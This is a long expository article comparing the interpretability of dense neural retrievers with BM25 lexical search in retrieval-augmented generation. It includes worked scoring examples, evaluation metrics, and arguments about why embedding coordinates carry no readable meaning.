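# Opacity of dense neural retrievers compared with lexical search

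## The search stage of a question-answering system and what it means to inspect it

A dense neural retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into separate long lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. Lexical retrieval, the older method, scores a document by the query words it contains. Unlike plain word matching, a dense retriever can find a relevant document that shares no words with the query. But its score is a single number with no explanation, whereas a person can trace a lexical score back to particular words. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for complex ranking models in general, which make impressive gains over classical models but are less transparent.

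The trade-off matters more now that language models answer questions from search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection and a language model uses them to write the answer. Organisations use RAG for private, specialised or fast-changing material, such as internal technical documentation and legal texts. The answer can cite its passages, and a reader can open them to check it. Learning why the system fetched those passages and not others is much harder.

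### From collection to cited answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) includes a small financial example that makes it easy to follow one question all the way through. A user asks by what percentage a company's revenue increased from 2023 to 2024.

Most of the work happens before the question arrives. The operator first cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. Engineers measure passage length in tokens, the whole words or pieces of words into which a language model splits text. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested passages of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens and checked, for each size, whether the correct answer survived the cutting and the removal of very short fragments. The answer can be lost during this preparation, before any search begins.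 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at sentence or section boundaries and letting neighbouring passages overlap a little, so that context carries over.

The operator then builds an index, which lets the search component find passages without searching the whole collection each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* advises storing two representations of every passage. One records its words and is used for exact matches, such as names and numbers. The other is an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text. In the *Systems-Level Analysis* experiments, each embedding had 384 numbers, whether the passage had 80 tokens or 140.

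When the question comes in, the retriever picks a short list of passages from the whole collection. In the example, it returns three: revenue was $8 million in 2023, revenue was $10 million in 2024, and the company has its headquarters in Zurich. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower model that reorders the list and passes on only the highest-ranked passages. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five passages per question. A good reranker would rank the Zurich passage below the other two. The remaining passages and the question go into a prompt, and the generator, a language model, writes that revenue increased by 25%. A system that gives citations shows the two revenue passages beside the answer.

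Kim and colleagues call retrieval the "primary decision-making component" of a question-answering system, and argue that the language model cannot compensate for relevant information that the retriever failed to fetch. This is true when the answer exists only in the collection. If a user asks for a company's unpublished 2024 revenue and the retriever misses the passage containing it, the model can answer correctly only by luck. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can often answer general-knowledge questions without any passages.

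### How the components score a passage

Lexical retrieval looks for the words of the query in each passage. BM25, the standard lexical formula, scores each match by how often the word occurs in the passage, how rare it is in the collection and how long the passage is. The characteristic failure of lexical retrieval is vocabulary mismatch. If a passage in the 2024 report uses "turnover" where the user typed "revenue", the word the user cared about adds nothing to that passage's score.

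A dense retriever embeds the query and each passage separately, then ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Because the passage embeddings do not depend on the query, the operator can compute them all in advance and embed only the query when a user submits it. The embeddings of "turnover" and "revenue" may well be close together, because the network learned from a large amount of text that uses the two words in similar ways.

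A cross-encoder, a common kind of reranker, takes the query and one passage together as a single input and outputs one relevance score. It usually ranks better because it can relate each word of the question to each word of the passage. However, it can't process passages before the query arrives, and it has to run once for every pair of query and passage. This makes it practical for a short list but impractical for millions of documents.

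### Recall, MRR and nDCG

Researchers compare these methods by running them on questions for which people have marked the relevant passages. Recall is the share of the relevant passages that the search finds. If two passages are relevant to the revenue question and the top three results include only one of them, recall at three is 0.5.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high a system ranks the first relevant passage. Each question's score is one divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, and MRR is the average of these scores. If the first relevant passages for three questions are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58.

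nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes account of the order of the whole top of the list and allows degrees of relevance. Each result has a grade $g_i$, which counts for less the further down it stands:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Normalized DCG (nDCG) divides the DCG by the DCG of the best possible order, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the search returns a passage that partly answers the question (grade 1), then one that doesn't answer it (grade 0), then one that answers it fully (grade 3). The DCG is 1 + 0 + 3/2 = 2.5. The best possible order gives 3 + 1/1.585, or about 3.63, so nDCG is about 0.69.

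All three need only the ranked list and the human labels, so a retriever can do very well on them while nobody knows how it arrives at its rankings. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the demand for interpretability in general arises because people want something from a model that its test scores do not capture.

### What "inspectable" can mean

Lipton's main complaint is that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that papers claim it without saying which one they mean. For a search component, at least four are worth keeping apart:

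1. The operator has published the scoring rule.
2. A person can recompute the score of a given document.
3. A person can predict how a changed document would rank.
4. A person can find out why a document is missing from the results.

Publication of a system's workings is the easiest kind of openness to get and perhaps the least useful. In *Can Semantic Search be more interpretable* (2024), Aaron Tay, an academic librarian who writes about AI search, separates transparency, which is knowing the algorithm, from interpretability, which is understanding a result. He was answering librarians who complained that vendors of neural search do not disclose their ranking algorithms. Google Scholar does not disclose its algorithm either, and librarians use it. PubMed, the medical literature database, discloses most of its method. It runs a Boolean match (a search on words joined by AND, OR and NOT),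 then BM25, then a model trained on users' clicks that reorders the top 500 results. Tay doubts that knowing this helps a librarian explain why a particular result ranks where it does. With dense retrieval, he thinks, even full knowledge of the algorithm leaves the reason for a ranking unknown. Many embedding models are free to download with all their parameters, so their workings are already public.

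Recomputing a score is a more demanding test. Under Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. BM25 comes close. Two widely used search engines, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, offer a function that breaks a score into its parts, and OpenSearch's *Explain API* recommends it for finding out why a search ranks results badly. In the sample output of Elastic's *Explain API*, a score of 1.694 is the product of 1.386, which reflects the rarity of the query word, and about 1.22, which reflects the word's count and the document's length. A person can check this with a pocket calculator.

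A computer can recompute a dense score too, but a person can't usefully do so. The model behind the 384-number embeddings above, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is tiny by current standards but still has 22 million parameters, according to Tay in *Why embedding vector search is probably one of the least objectionable use of AI* (2025). Lipton also asks whether each part of a calculation has an intuitive meaning. The rarity of a word has one, but nobody assigned one to the 212th number of an embedding. Large dense systems also commonly save time with approximate nearest neighbour search, which skips most of the comparisons, and Tay warns that repeating a query can then return somewhat different results.

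In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose testing explanations by whether people can use them to predict a model's behavior. People see an input and an explanation and predict the output, or they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. In search, one could show someone a passage ranked fifth, add a sentence to it and ask whether it will move up or down. For BM25, the person can answer mostly by counting words, since another "revenue" pushes the passage up and the extra length pulls it down slightly. For a dense retriever, the new sentence can change every number in the embedding. Tay applies this standard even to ColBERT and SPLADE, two neural retrievers that keep information about individual words. He writes that their results make sense after the fact but that a user cannot predict them in advance,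 so he still ranks them below plain Boolean search.

It is usually hardest to learn why a document is missing from the results. Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, argue that explainability research has neglected this question, although missing a document can be a serious error in patent, legal and clinical search. In Boolean search, a document is missing because it lacks a required word. Dense retrieval has no such requirement and scores every passage, so the only immediate explanation is that the missing passage scored below the cut-off.

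A RAG pipeline can also lose a passage when it splits documents into chunks or reranks the results. The pipeline in the *Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework* saves the output of each stage separately, with ranks, scores and page numbers, so an engineer can see where a passage disappeared. These records do not show why a passage scored low. Chunk coverage, which Kim and colleagues propose, measures the fraction of a collection that a set of test questions retrieves at least once (3% if every question on a 100-passage collection retrieves the same three passages). It also does not show why the other passages were never retrieved.

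Chandna and Sen's method looks for words that would raise the rank of a document missing from the top results if added to it. It trains a simple classifier to predict which documents the retrieval model ranks at the top for one query, then searches for additions that would change the classifier's prediction. They tested it on three collections, using 100 queries from each and five documents from outside the top ten for every query. Across the retrieval models, the suggested words improved the document's rank in about 70% of cases. But any rise in rank counts as a success, even if the document stays outside the top ten, and a typical suggestion contains ten or more new words.

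In commercial products, some of the four ideas can hold without the others. Tay, in *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines* (2025), compared several assistants that librarians now encounter. The Web of Science assistant has a language model write a Boolean query, then displays the query and runs it. When Tay ran the displayed query himself, he got the same top eight results in the same order. Nobody outside the company knows the prompt, and the same question produced a different query about one time in five, but users can see why any given paper appears. Scopus AI also displays a Boolean query but merges its results with those of an embedding search, and the only explanation for papers found by the embedding search is a similarity score. Tay's tests were informal, as he says, but they suggest that interpretability depends less on whether a system uses a language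 model than on where it uses learned scoring.

### Explanations and their faithfulness

When a model's calculation is unreadable, researchers often use a separate method to explain a score after the model has computed it. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) lists the usual methods, which assign each word an importance, find a small edit that reverses a ranking, or build a simple surrogate model, such as BM25 with an expanded word list, that produces nearly the same ranking as the neural model.

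An explanation of a retriever's results can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A faithful explanation of a retriever's score reports what determined that score. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. User approval and better user performance are therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

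It is less clear what would count as evidence that an explanation is faithful. A common substitute is fidelity, which Anand and colleagues define as the degree to which an explanation can reproduce the model's decisions. But a surrogate might agree with a retriever on every test query for different reasons. Treating agreement as faithfulness assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg say much of the literature leaves unstated. They expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. They also want models that are supposedly interpretable by design to be tested in the same way as other models. A later revision of the survey by Saha and colleagues, covering work up to 2025, reports that a workshop on explainable retrieval that year still found no definitive way to evaluate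 explanations.

RAG engineers use "faithfulness" differently, to mean the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. The 25% answer scores a perfect 1.0. If the collection had also held a superseded report giving 2024 revenue as $9 million, and the retriever had fetched that report instead, the system would have answered 12.5%, with a citation, and again scored 1.0. A reader who opened the cited passage would have found the $9 million figure there.

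People value RAG because they can read its sources. In many systems a learned model chooses those sources, and *Xetrieval* (2026), which tries to explain dense retrieval, still describes the semantic basis of dense retrieval scores as opaque. The question is how far anyone can find out why the model chose those sources and, if they cannot, whether a readable answer is worth much as a form of inspection.

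## How BM25 computes a score a person can check

Suppose a reader searches a medical library of 10,000 documents for "aspirin dosage", where 100 documents contain "aspirin" and 1,000 contain "dosage". BM25 needs little more than those three counts to score a document, and a person can do the arithmetic on paper.

BM25 computes a number of points for each query word in a document and adds them up:

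$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{(k_1 + 1)\, f_t}{f_t + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{L}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the query words $t$. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. $f_t$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $L$ is the document's length, and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average length. The operator sets $k_1$ and $b$, commonly to 1.2 and 0.75. The first factor measures how rare the word is. The second reflects how often it occurs in the document, with a correction for length.

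### Where the parts come from

The first factor is inverse document frequency, or idf. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a word that occurs in many documents does little to separate the relevant few from the rest, however precise its meaning. In one of her test collections, the word stem "flow-" occurred in 144 of 200 documents. But people rely on common words when they search, and deleting them from queries in another collection cut the highest recall the search could reach from 75% to 25%. So she kept the common words and gave them less weight. In the 200-document collection, a word found in 90 documents had a weight of 2, and a word found in three had a weight of 7. Weighted matching clearly beat unweighted matching on all three of her collections.

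In the medical library, idf is 4.60 for "aspirin" and 2.30 for "dosage". These values depend on the collection, not on what the words mean. In an archive where every document mentions aspirin, the word's idf would be close to zero.

Spärck Jones offered idf as a sensible rule of thumb. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, traces how it acquired a theory, which he and Spärck Jones published in 1976. They started from the principle that a search engine should rank documents by their probability of being relevant. If $p$ is the probability that a relevant document contains a given word, and $q$ the probability that an irrelevant one does, the word's ideal weight is

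$$\log \frac{p\,(1 - q)}{(1 - p)\,q}$$

Until someone has judged some documents, $p$ is unknown, so the simplest choice is to set it to one half. Nearly all documents are irrelevant to any one query, so $q$ is roughly the share of the whole collection that contains the word. For "aspirin" that share is 1%, so the weight is the natural logarithm of 99, which is again 4.60.

The theory also explains why BM25 adds up separate contributions from individual words. It assumes that words occur independently of one another within the set of relevant documents and within the set of irrelevant ones. Their probabilities can then be multiplied, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) concede that words are not generally independent in this way, and that the obvious reason to assume they are is to get a simple formula.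 BM25's inventors accepted the assumption knowing it was false, and this is one reason a score is easy to break down by word.

The setting $k_1$ controls how much repeated occurrences of a word add to the score. In the underlying theory, a document either is or isn't about the concept a word stands for, and the number of occurrences is evidence of which. The first "aspirin" is strong evidence, but the tenth adds little, because even certainty that the document is about aspirin would raise the score only by a limited amount. The full model has five unknown quantities for every query word, which made it almost unusable, so the inventors of BM25 chose a simple curve of roughly the right shape. In a document of average length, the first "aspirin" adds 4.60 points, the second 1.73 and the third 0.90. The total can't exceed 10.12, however often the word appears. A lower $k_1$ makes the curve flatten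 sooner.

The setting $b$ controls how much BM25 corrects for document length. Robertson and Zaragoza give two reasons why a document might be long. Its author may be wordy, in which case the engine should divide the word counts by the length, or it may cover more material, in which case the engine should leave the counts alone. Real collections contain both kinds, so BM25 makes a partial correction. The correction is complete at $b = 1$, and there is none at $b = 0$. At $b = 0.75$, a single "aspirin" adds 3.26 points to the score of a document twice the average length, compared with 4.60 for a document of average length.

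BM25, which appeared in 1994, combines a term weight derived from a probabilistic model, a simple curve that approximates the one predicted by a more complicated theory, and a compromise on how to adjust for document length. A person can explain what each part is for, although theory alone does not determine its exact form.

### The inverted index

A search engine only has to score the documents that contain at least one of the query words. When the operator loads the collection, the engine builds an inverted index, which is similar to the index at the back of a book. It lists the documents that contain each word and how many times the word occurs in each. To answer "aspirin dosage", the engine merges the list of 100 documents with the list of 1,000 and adds up each document's points, so it scores at most 1,100 of the 10,000 documents. It can skip the rest because an absent word adds exactly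 zero to the score, which Robertson and Zaragoza's derivation ensures by shifting the weights.

Outsiders can repeat the whole BM25 computation. In *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (2020), Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues copied the inverted index from Lucene, the open-source search library on which Elasticsearch runs, into an ordinary database and wrote BM25 as a database query. Their results matched Lucene's apart from tiny rounding differences, so the index and the formula were enough to reproduce the ranking.

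### Three documents scored by hand

A patient leaflet of average length contains "aspirin" three times and "dosage" once. Its points are

$$4.60 \times \frac{2.2 \times 3}{3 + 1.2} = 7.23 \quad \text{and} \quad 2.30 \times \frac{2.2 \times 1}{1 + 1.2} = 2.30$$

which add up to 9.53. A review article twice as long as the average contains "aspirin" once and never uses "dosage". Its length raises the 1.2 in the denominator to 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 2) = 2.1, so it scores 4.60 × 2.2 / 3.1 = 3.26. A pharmacist's note of average length says only "acetylsalicylic acid dose", which is another way of writing the query. It scores 0.

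The leaflet ranked first, with about three quarters of its score coming from its three uses of "aspirin" and the rest from "dosage".

The review scores 6.27 points lower than the leaflet, and a person can account for the whole gap by turning the leaflet into the review one step at a time. Removing "dosage" lowers the score by 2.30, cutting "aspirin" from three occurrences to one lowers it by another 2.63, and doubling the length lowers it by the remaining 1.34.

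With BM25, a person can pass Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction test using arithmetic alone, for example by working out how an added word would change the scores. Adding one "dosage" to the review would raise its score to 4.90, still well behind the leaflet. To overtake the leaflet at its present length, the review would have to contain "aspirin" 34 times, or eight times if it also contained one "dosage". Adding one "aspirin" to the pharmacist's note would raise its score from 0 to about 4.6 and put it ahead of the review. It would also make "aspirin" very slightly less rare, which would lower the score of every other document containing the word by at most about 0.02 points.

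The pharmacist's note contains neither query term, so it is on neither of the lists that the engine merges, and it scores zero. This is a case of vocabulary mismatch. With no evidence linking a word outside the query to relevance, the theory gives that word no weight, so "acetylsalicylic" adds nothing to the score, just as "carburettor" would add nothing. The note would score zero even if it were the best answer in the library.

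Engineers had a partial remedy long before neural search. In the method Robertson and Zaragoza describe, a user marks some results as relevant, and the engine adds to the query perhaps ten words that occur in many of those results and are rare elsewhere. If the marked documents use both names of the drug, "acetylsalicylic" may join the query and the note gets a score. A user can read the added words, so the new score is as easy to check as the old one. An automatic version assumes that the top five or ten results are relevant. It improves results on average but tends to fail when the first results are poor, as they often are for the queries that most need help.

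### The retrieval axioms

In *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004) stated six rules, now usually called retrieval axioms, that any sensible scoring formula should follow. The axioms came ten years after BM25 and formalise properties that it and other successful formulas already shared. Each axiom corresponds to a part of the BM25 formula.

| Axiom | Part of BM25 | In the medical library |
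|---|---|---|
| More occurrences of a query word raise the score | $f_t$ | A fourth "aspirin" in place of another word adds 0.56 to the leaflet |
| Each further occurrence adds less than the one before | $k_1$ | 4.60, then 1.73, then 0.90 |
| With equal total occurrences, the rarer word counts for more | idf | 4.60 for "aspirin", 2.30 for "dosage" |
| Adding a word that is not in the query does not raise the score | $b$ | One "aspirin" earns 4.60 at average length and 3.26 at double |
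| Pasting a document's text in twice does not lower its score | $f_t$ and $b$ together | The doubled leaflet scores 9.97 |
| One more query word outweighs the length it adds | $f_t$ and $b$ together | Adding "aspirin" to a 300-word leaflet takes it from 9.53 to 10.08 |

Because BM25 is a formula, Fang and colleagues could use algebra to find when it obeys each axiom, for every possible document at once. It obeys them only under certain conditions. The original idf has no "1 +" inside the logarithm, so it turns negative for a word found in more than half of the documents. For "flow-" in Spärck Jones's collection it is about −0.94, so every further mention of "flow" would lower a document's score. The version with the "1 +", which Lucene uses, gives 0.33. Fang and colleagues removed the negative values in a slightly different way, which improved results on wordy queries because these contain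 more common words.

The axiom about rarer words still fails in some cases after that repair. One example is a document of the same length as the leaflet that contains "aspirin" four times and "dosage" never. Both documents contain four query words in total, but this one has more of the rarer word, so by the axiom it should score higher. BM25 gives it 7.79 against the leaflet's 9.53, because a first "dosage" adds more to the score than a fourth "aspirin". Most people who searched for a dosage would probably prefer BM25's ranking. The axioms are useful for checking a formula, but breaking one is not always a fault.

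### Where checking gets harder

The formula uses word counts that other software produces. That software splits the text into words (tokenisation) and often cuts them to stems (stemming), such as "librar-" and "comput-" in Spärck Jones's collections. If a stemmer reduced "dosage" and "dose" to the same stem, the pharmacist's note would score up to 2.30 instead of 0. Someone explaining the result from the original text can therefore start with the wrong word counts. Kamphuis and colleagues observe that mundane choices, such as which very common words to ignore, often affect results more than the choice between versions of BM25.

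BM25 has many versions. Kamphuis and colleagues compared eight on three news collections and found no significant differences in ranking quality. On one collection, average precision, a measure of ranking quality, ranged only from 0.2516 to 0.2571. Someone checking a score still needs to know which version produced it. The Lucene version they studied leaves out the factor $k_1 + 1$, so the leaflet would score 4.33 instead of 9.53, although the order of the results would stay the same. Lucene also rounds document lengths to one of 256 values to save space, so a calculation from the exact length may give a slightly different score.

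The two settings are harder to justify. Robertson and Zaragoza say that the theory gives no guidance on $k_1$ and $b$. Researchers tune them on queries with known relevant documents, and find that values of 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$ and 0.5 to 0.8 for $b$ usually work reasonably well. Pyserini, a research toolkit, uses 0.9 and 0.4 instead. The choice can change the order of results. For example, one document might be three times the average length and contain "aspirin" twice, while another is of average length and contains it once. For the query "aspirin", the settings in the medical library rank the shorter document first, by 4.60 to 4.05, while Pyserini's rank the longer one first, by 4.83 to 4.60. A person can see that the settings caused the reversal, but the only reason to prefer one pair is that it did better on a particular set of test queries.

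Versions of BM25 with more settings have more values that have to be tuned. BM25F extends BM25 to documents with separate parts, such as a title and a body. Robertson and Zaragoza report the values tuned for two web search tasks in 2003. A word in the title counted 38.4 times as much as one in the body on the first task, and 13.5 times on the second. It makes sense that titles should count for more, but nobody could give a reason for the exact figure of 38.4 beyond its results.

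Long queries cause a different difficulty. The query "aspirin dosage" produces two contributions, which a person can read at a glance. If the query is a 300-word description of a problem, a document might match a hundred of its words, each worth a fraction of a point. The list of contributions would still be complete and correct, but it would hardly help a person understand why the document scored as it did.

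Long queries also repeat words, which search engines handle differently. In the query "Best dog toys for rambunctious dog", engines based on Lucene count "dog" twice, while Terrier, another search engine, applies a further setting and counts it 1.8 times (softwaredoug, 2026). In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a larger discrepancy when their BM25 results on BRIGHT, a benchmark of long questions that take reasoning to answer, did not match the published ones. They traced the difference to a poorly documented detail: the original software had applied BM25 weighting to the query as well as to the documents. This squares the idf, so "aspirin" would count about four times as much as "dosage" instead of twice. Weighting the query raised average nDCG over the top ten results from 13.7% to 14.8%, but the gain largely failed to carry over to other benchmarks.

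BM25 is often only one step in commercial search. Robertson and Zaragoza describe adding evidence that does not depend on the query, such as PageRank, which estimates a web page's importance from the links to it. They also mention ranking functions of their own with more than a dozen tuned parameters. Kamphuis and colleagues note that BM25 now typically supplies candidates to a learned reranker. *BM25*, a short article from the British Computer Society's search specialists (BCS IRSG), complains that most vendors claim to use BM25 but never go into details, and that their reranking is the "magic dust". Where a learned model sets the final order, as in PubMed, the BM25 arithmetic can explain why a document was a candidate but not its final rank.

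Even when BM25 alone decides the order, a person who can account for every point of a document's score still has to open the document to find out whether it answers the question. The formula is derived from the probability that a document is relevant, but the derivation drops everything that does not affect the ranking, so the leaflet's 9.53 is not a probability. The formula also ignores word order. Robertson and Zaragoza defend this by arguing that people could often judge a document's relevance even with its words scrambled, and that attempts to use word position have brought only small gains. But the leaflet would still score 9.53 if it gave the aspirin dosage for dogs, or if its only sentence about dosage was an instruction to ask a doctor.

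## How a dense retriever computes a score and why its numbers give no reasons

For the query "aspirin dosage", BM25 gives a note on "acetylsalicylic acid dose" a score of zero. A dense retriever can rank the same note near the top because it compares lists of numbers, so the texts do not need to share a word. A person can write down every step of that comparison, but the numbers in it, unlike BM25's word counts, do not stand for anything a person chose or named.

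### From text to score

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) tested DPR, an early and influential dense retriever, on English Wikipedia, which they split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

The software first splits the text into tokens and gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers. A transformer encoder, the kind of neural network that most language models use, then recomputes these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, every token's new vector depends on the vectors of the other tokens. By the last layer, the vector at "dose" contains information from "acetylsalicylic" and "acid", so it no longer represents only that word.

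The next step, pooling, turns the token vectors into one vector, which has the same length for a five-word question as for a 100-word passage. Some models average the token vectors, and others take the largest value in each dimension. DPR puts a special marker in front of the text and keeps only the marker's final vector, which has 768 numbers.

Finally, the retriever compares the query vector $q$ with the passage vector $d$. DPR uses the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Many other models use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

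$$q \cdot d = \sum_i q_i d_i \qquad\qquad \cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The cosine depends only on the directions of the vectors, while the dot product also grows with their lengths, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains. If a model scales every vector to length one, the two measures are equal.

This design is called a bi-encoder because it encodes the two texts separately. DPR trains one network for questions and another for passages. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that one network more often encodes both texts.

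A BM25 score is a dot product too. For "aspirin dosage", the query vector has a 1 for each word and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. The patient leaflet's vector has 7.23 for "aspirin" and 2.30 for "dosage", so the dot product is 9.53. Since both methods add up products, the opacity of a dense score comes from the products themselves. Each product in the BM25 sum corresponds to a word, and most are zero. A DPR score is the sum of 768 products, nearly all of them nonzero, and none corresponds to a word or any other labeled feature.

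### What the training rewards

A dense retriever learns from examples. Each consists of a question, a passage marked as relevant and several passages treated as irrelevant. If $s^+$ is the score of the relevant passage and $s^-_j$ are the scores of the others, the contrastive loss that DPR uses is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_j e^{s^-_j}}$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make this number smaller. Suppose the leaflet is the relevant passage and scores 5, while two other passages score 3 and 1. The loss is 0.14. If the leaflet and the second passage swap scores, the loss rises to 2.14. Adding 100 to all three scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gaps between the relevant passage's score and the others. Even when the relevant passage already scores highest, widening those gaps lowers the loss a little.

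The formula does not refer to drug names, doses or any other criterion. A network could put the leaflet first because it connects "aspirin" with the drug, or because leaflets have a recognisable style and the other two passages are news stories. The loss would be the same in either case if the scores were the same.

The choice of negatives, the irrelevant passages used in training, affects what the network learns but doesn't explain its scores. DPR trains on 128 questions at a time, and for each question the relevant passages of the other 127 serve as negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues add one harder negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. To score it below the relevant passage, the network has to use something besides shared words, but the loss doesn't specify what.

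The relevance labels are also crude. For three of DPR's five datasets, the researchers had questions and answers but no marked passages, so they labeled the highest-ranked BM25 passage containing the answer as relevant. A passage can contain the right name or date without answering the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that most queries in MS MARCO, a widely used collection of web search queries, have only one passage marked as relevant, although the collection probably holds others. Training can then lower the score of an unmarked passage that answers the question.

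As a result, it is hard to say even in general terms what a high score measures. Opitz and colleagues list several possibilities, including similar meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance and overlap in wording, and the score combines them in unknown proportions.

The training nevertheless works well. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, DPR scored lower than BM25, 63.2% to 68.8%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because people wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the passage and reused its words.

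### Why the coordinates are not reasons

A dense score cannot be explained the way a BM25 score can, by listing the products and looking for the largest. A small example shows why.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the query was $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the document $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. Each coordinate contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the score of 0.96, so the two appear to matter equally.

Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the query to about (−0.14, 0.99) and the document to about (0.14, 0.99). The first coordinate now contributes −0.02 and the second 0.98. The score is still 0.96, but the second coordinate appears to account for all of it, and the first slightly lowers it.

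The same thing happens with 768 numbers. An orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

$$(Rq) \cdot (Rd) = q^\top R^\top R\, d = q \cdot d$$

Applying the same rotation to every passage and question vector preserves their dot products and lengths, so every cosine stays the same. An operator could rotate all 21 million passage vectors in DPR, apply the same rotation to each incoming question, and return exactly the same results, but every breakdown of a score by coordinate would be different. The training loss would also be the same, since it depends on the vectors only through their scores. A statement such as "coordinate 212 contributed most" therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, which does not affect the ranking.

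Rotating the BM25 vectors would also make them unreadable without changing any score. Nobody does this, because BM25 starts with an axis for each word. A dense retriever has no original word axes that could be recovered by undoing a rotation.

The rotation argument shows only that the score and the loss give no reason to expect individual coordinates to mean anything. Details of the network or the training software might still favour some coordinates. More importantly, an embedding can have meaningful directions that do not line up with its coordinate axes. If texts about medicine all point roughly along (0.6, 0.8), then after the rotation they all point roughly along (−0.14, 0.99). Measuring along the corresponding direction picks out the same texts before and after the rotation.

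Finding such directions takes more information than a single score. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, used independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for axes along which the values in many embeddings vary as independently as possible. Most values along the new axes were small, which made each axis easier to interpret, and they could read a cosine as a sum of similarities in meaning, one for each axis. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an embedding as a few active features from a large learned set, serve a similar purpose. Both methods are compatible with the rotation argument, but someone still has to name each axis or feature and check that the name is right.

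### What a cosine value depends on

A cosine can also depend on training choices that do not affect the model's predictions. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) demonstrates this for the simple linear models behind many recommender systems. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the item. Under one common training objective, a coordinate can be multiplied by any positive number in all the item vectors and divided by the same number in all the user vectors. This can change the cosines but leaves every prediction the same, so the objective does not determine which version the model learns.

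In the following example, each film's first coordinate is multiplied by three and its second is divided by three, while the user's first coordinate is divided by three and the second is multiplied by three.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (0.67, 3) |
| Film A | (1, 1) | (3, 0.33) |
| Film B | (1, −1) | (3, −0.33) |
| Prediction for film A | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for film B | 1 | 1 |
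| Cosine between the films | 0 | 0.98 |

The films go from unrelated to nearly identical, while the model's predictions stay the same. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, and different rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. A second common objective, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, does not allow the rescaling and gives unique cosines.

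Researchers disagree about how far this applies to dense retrievers. The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but blames the training objective. He argues that if training keeps every vector at length one, the rescaling is impossible because it would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, since the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on the cosine as one remedy.

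Bouhsine's reply seems right for many current embedding models, since *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes normalising during contrastive training as common practice. The warning still applies to anyone who ranks by cosine using a model trained on raw dot products, such as DPR. Stretching DPR's question vectors along one dimension and shrinking its passage vectors by the same factor along that dimension would leave its loss unchanged but could alter every cosine.

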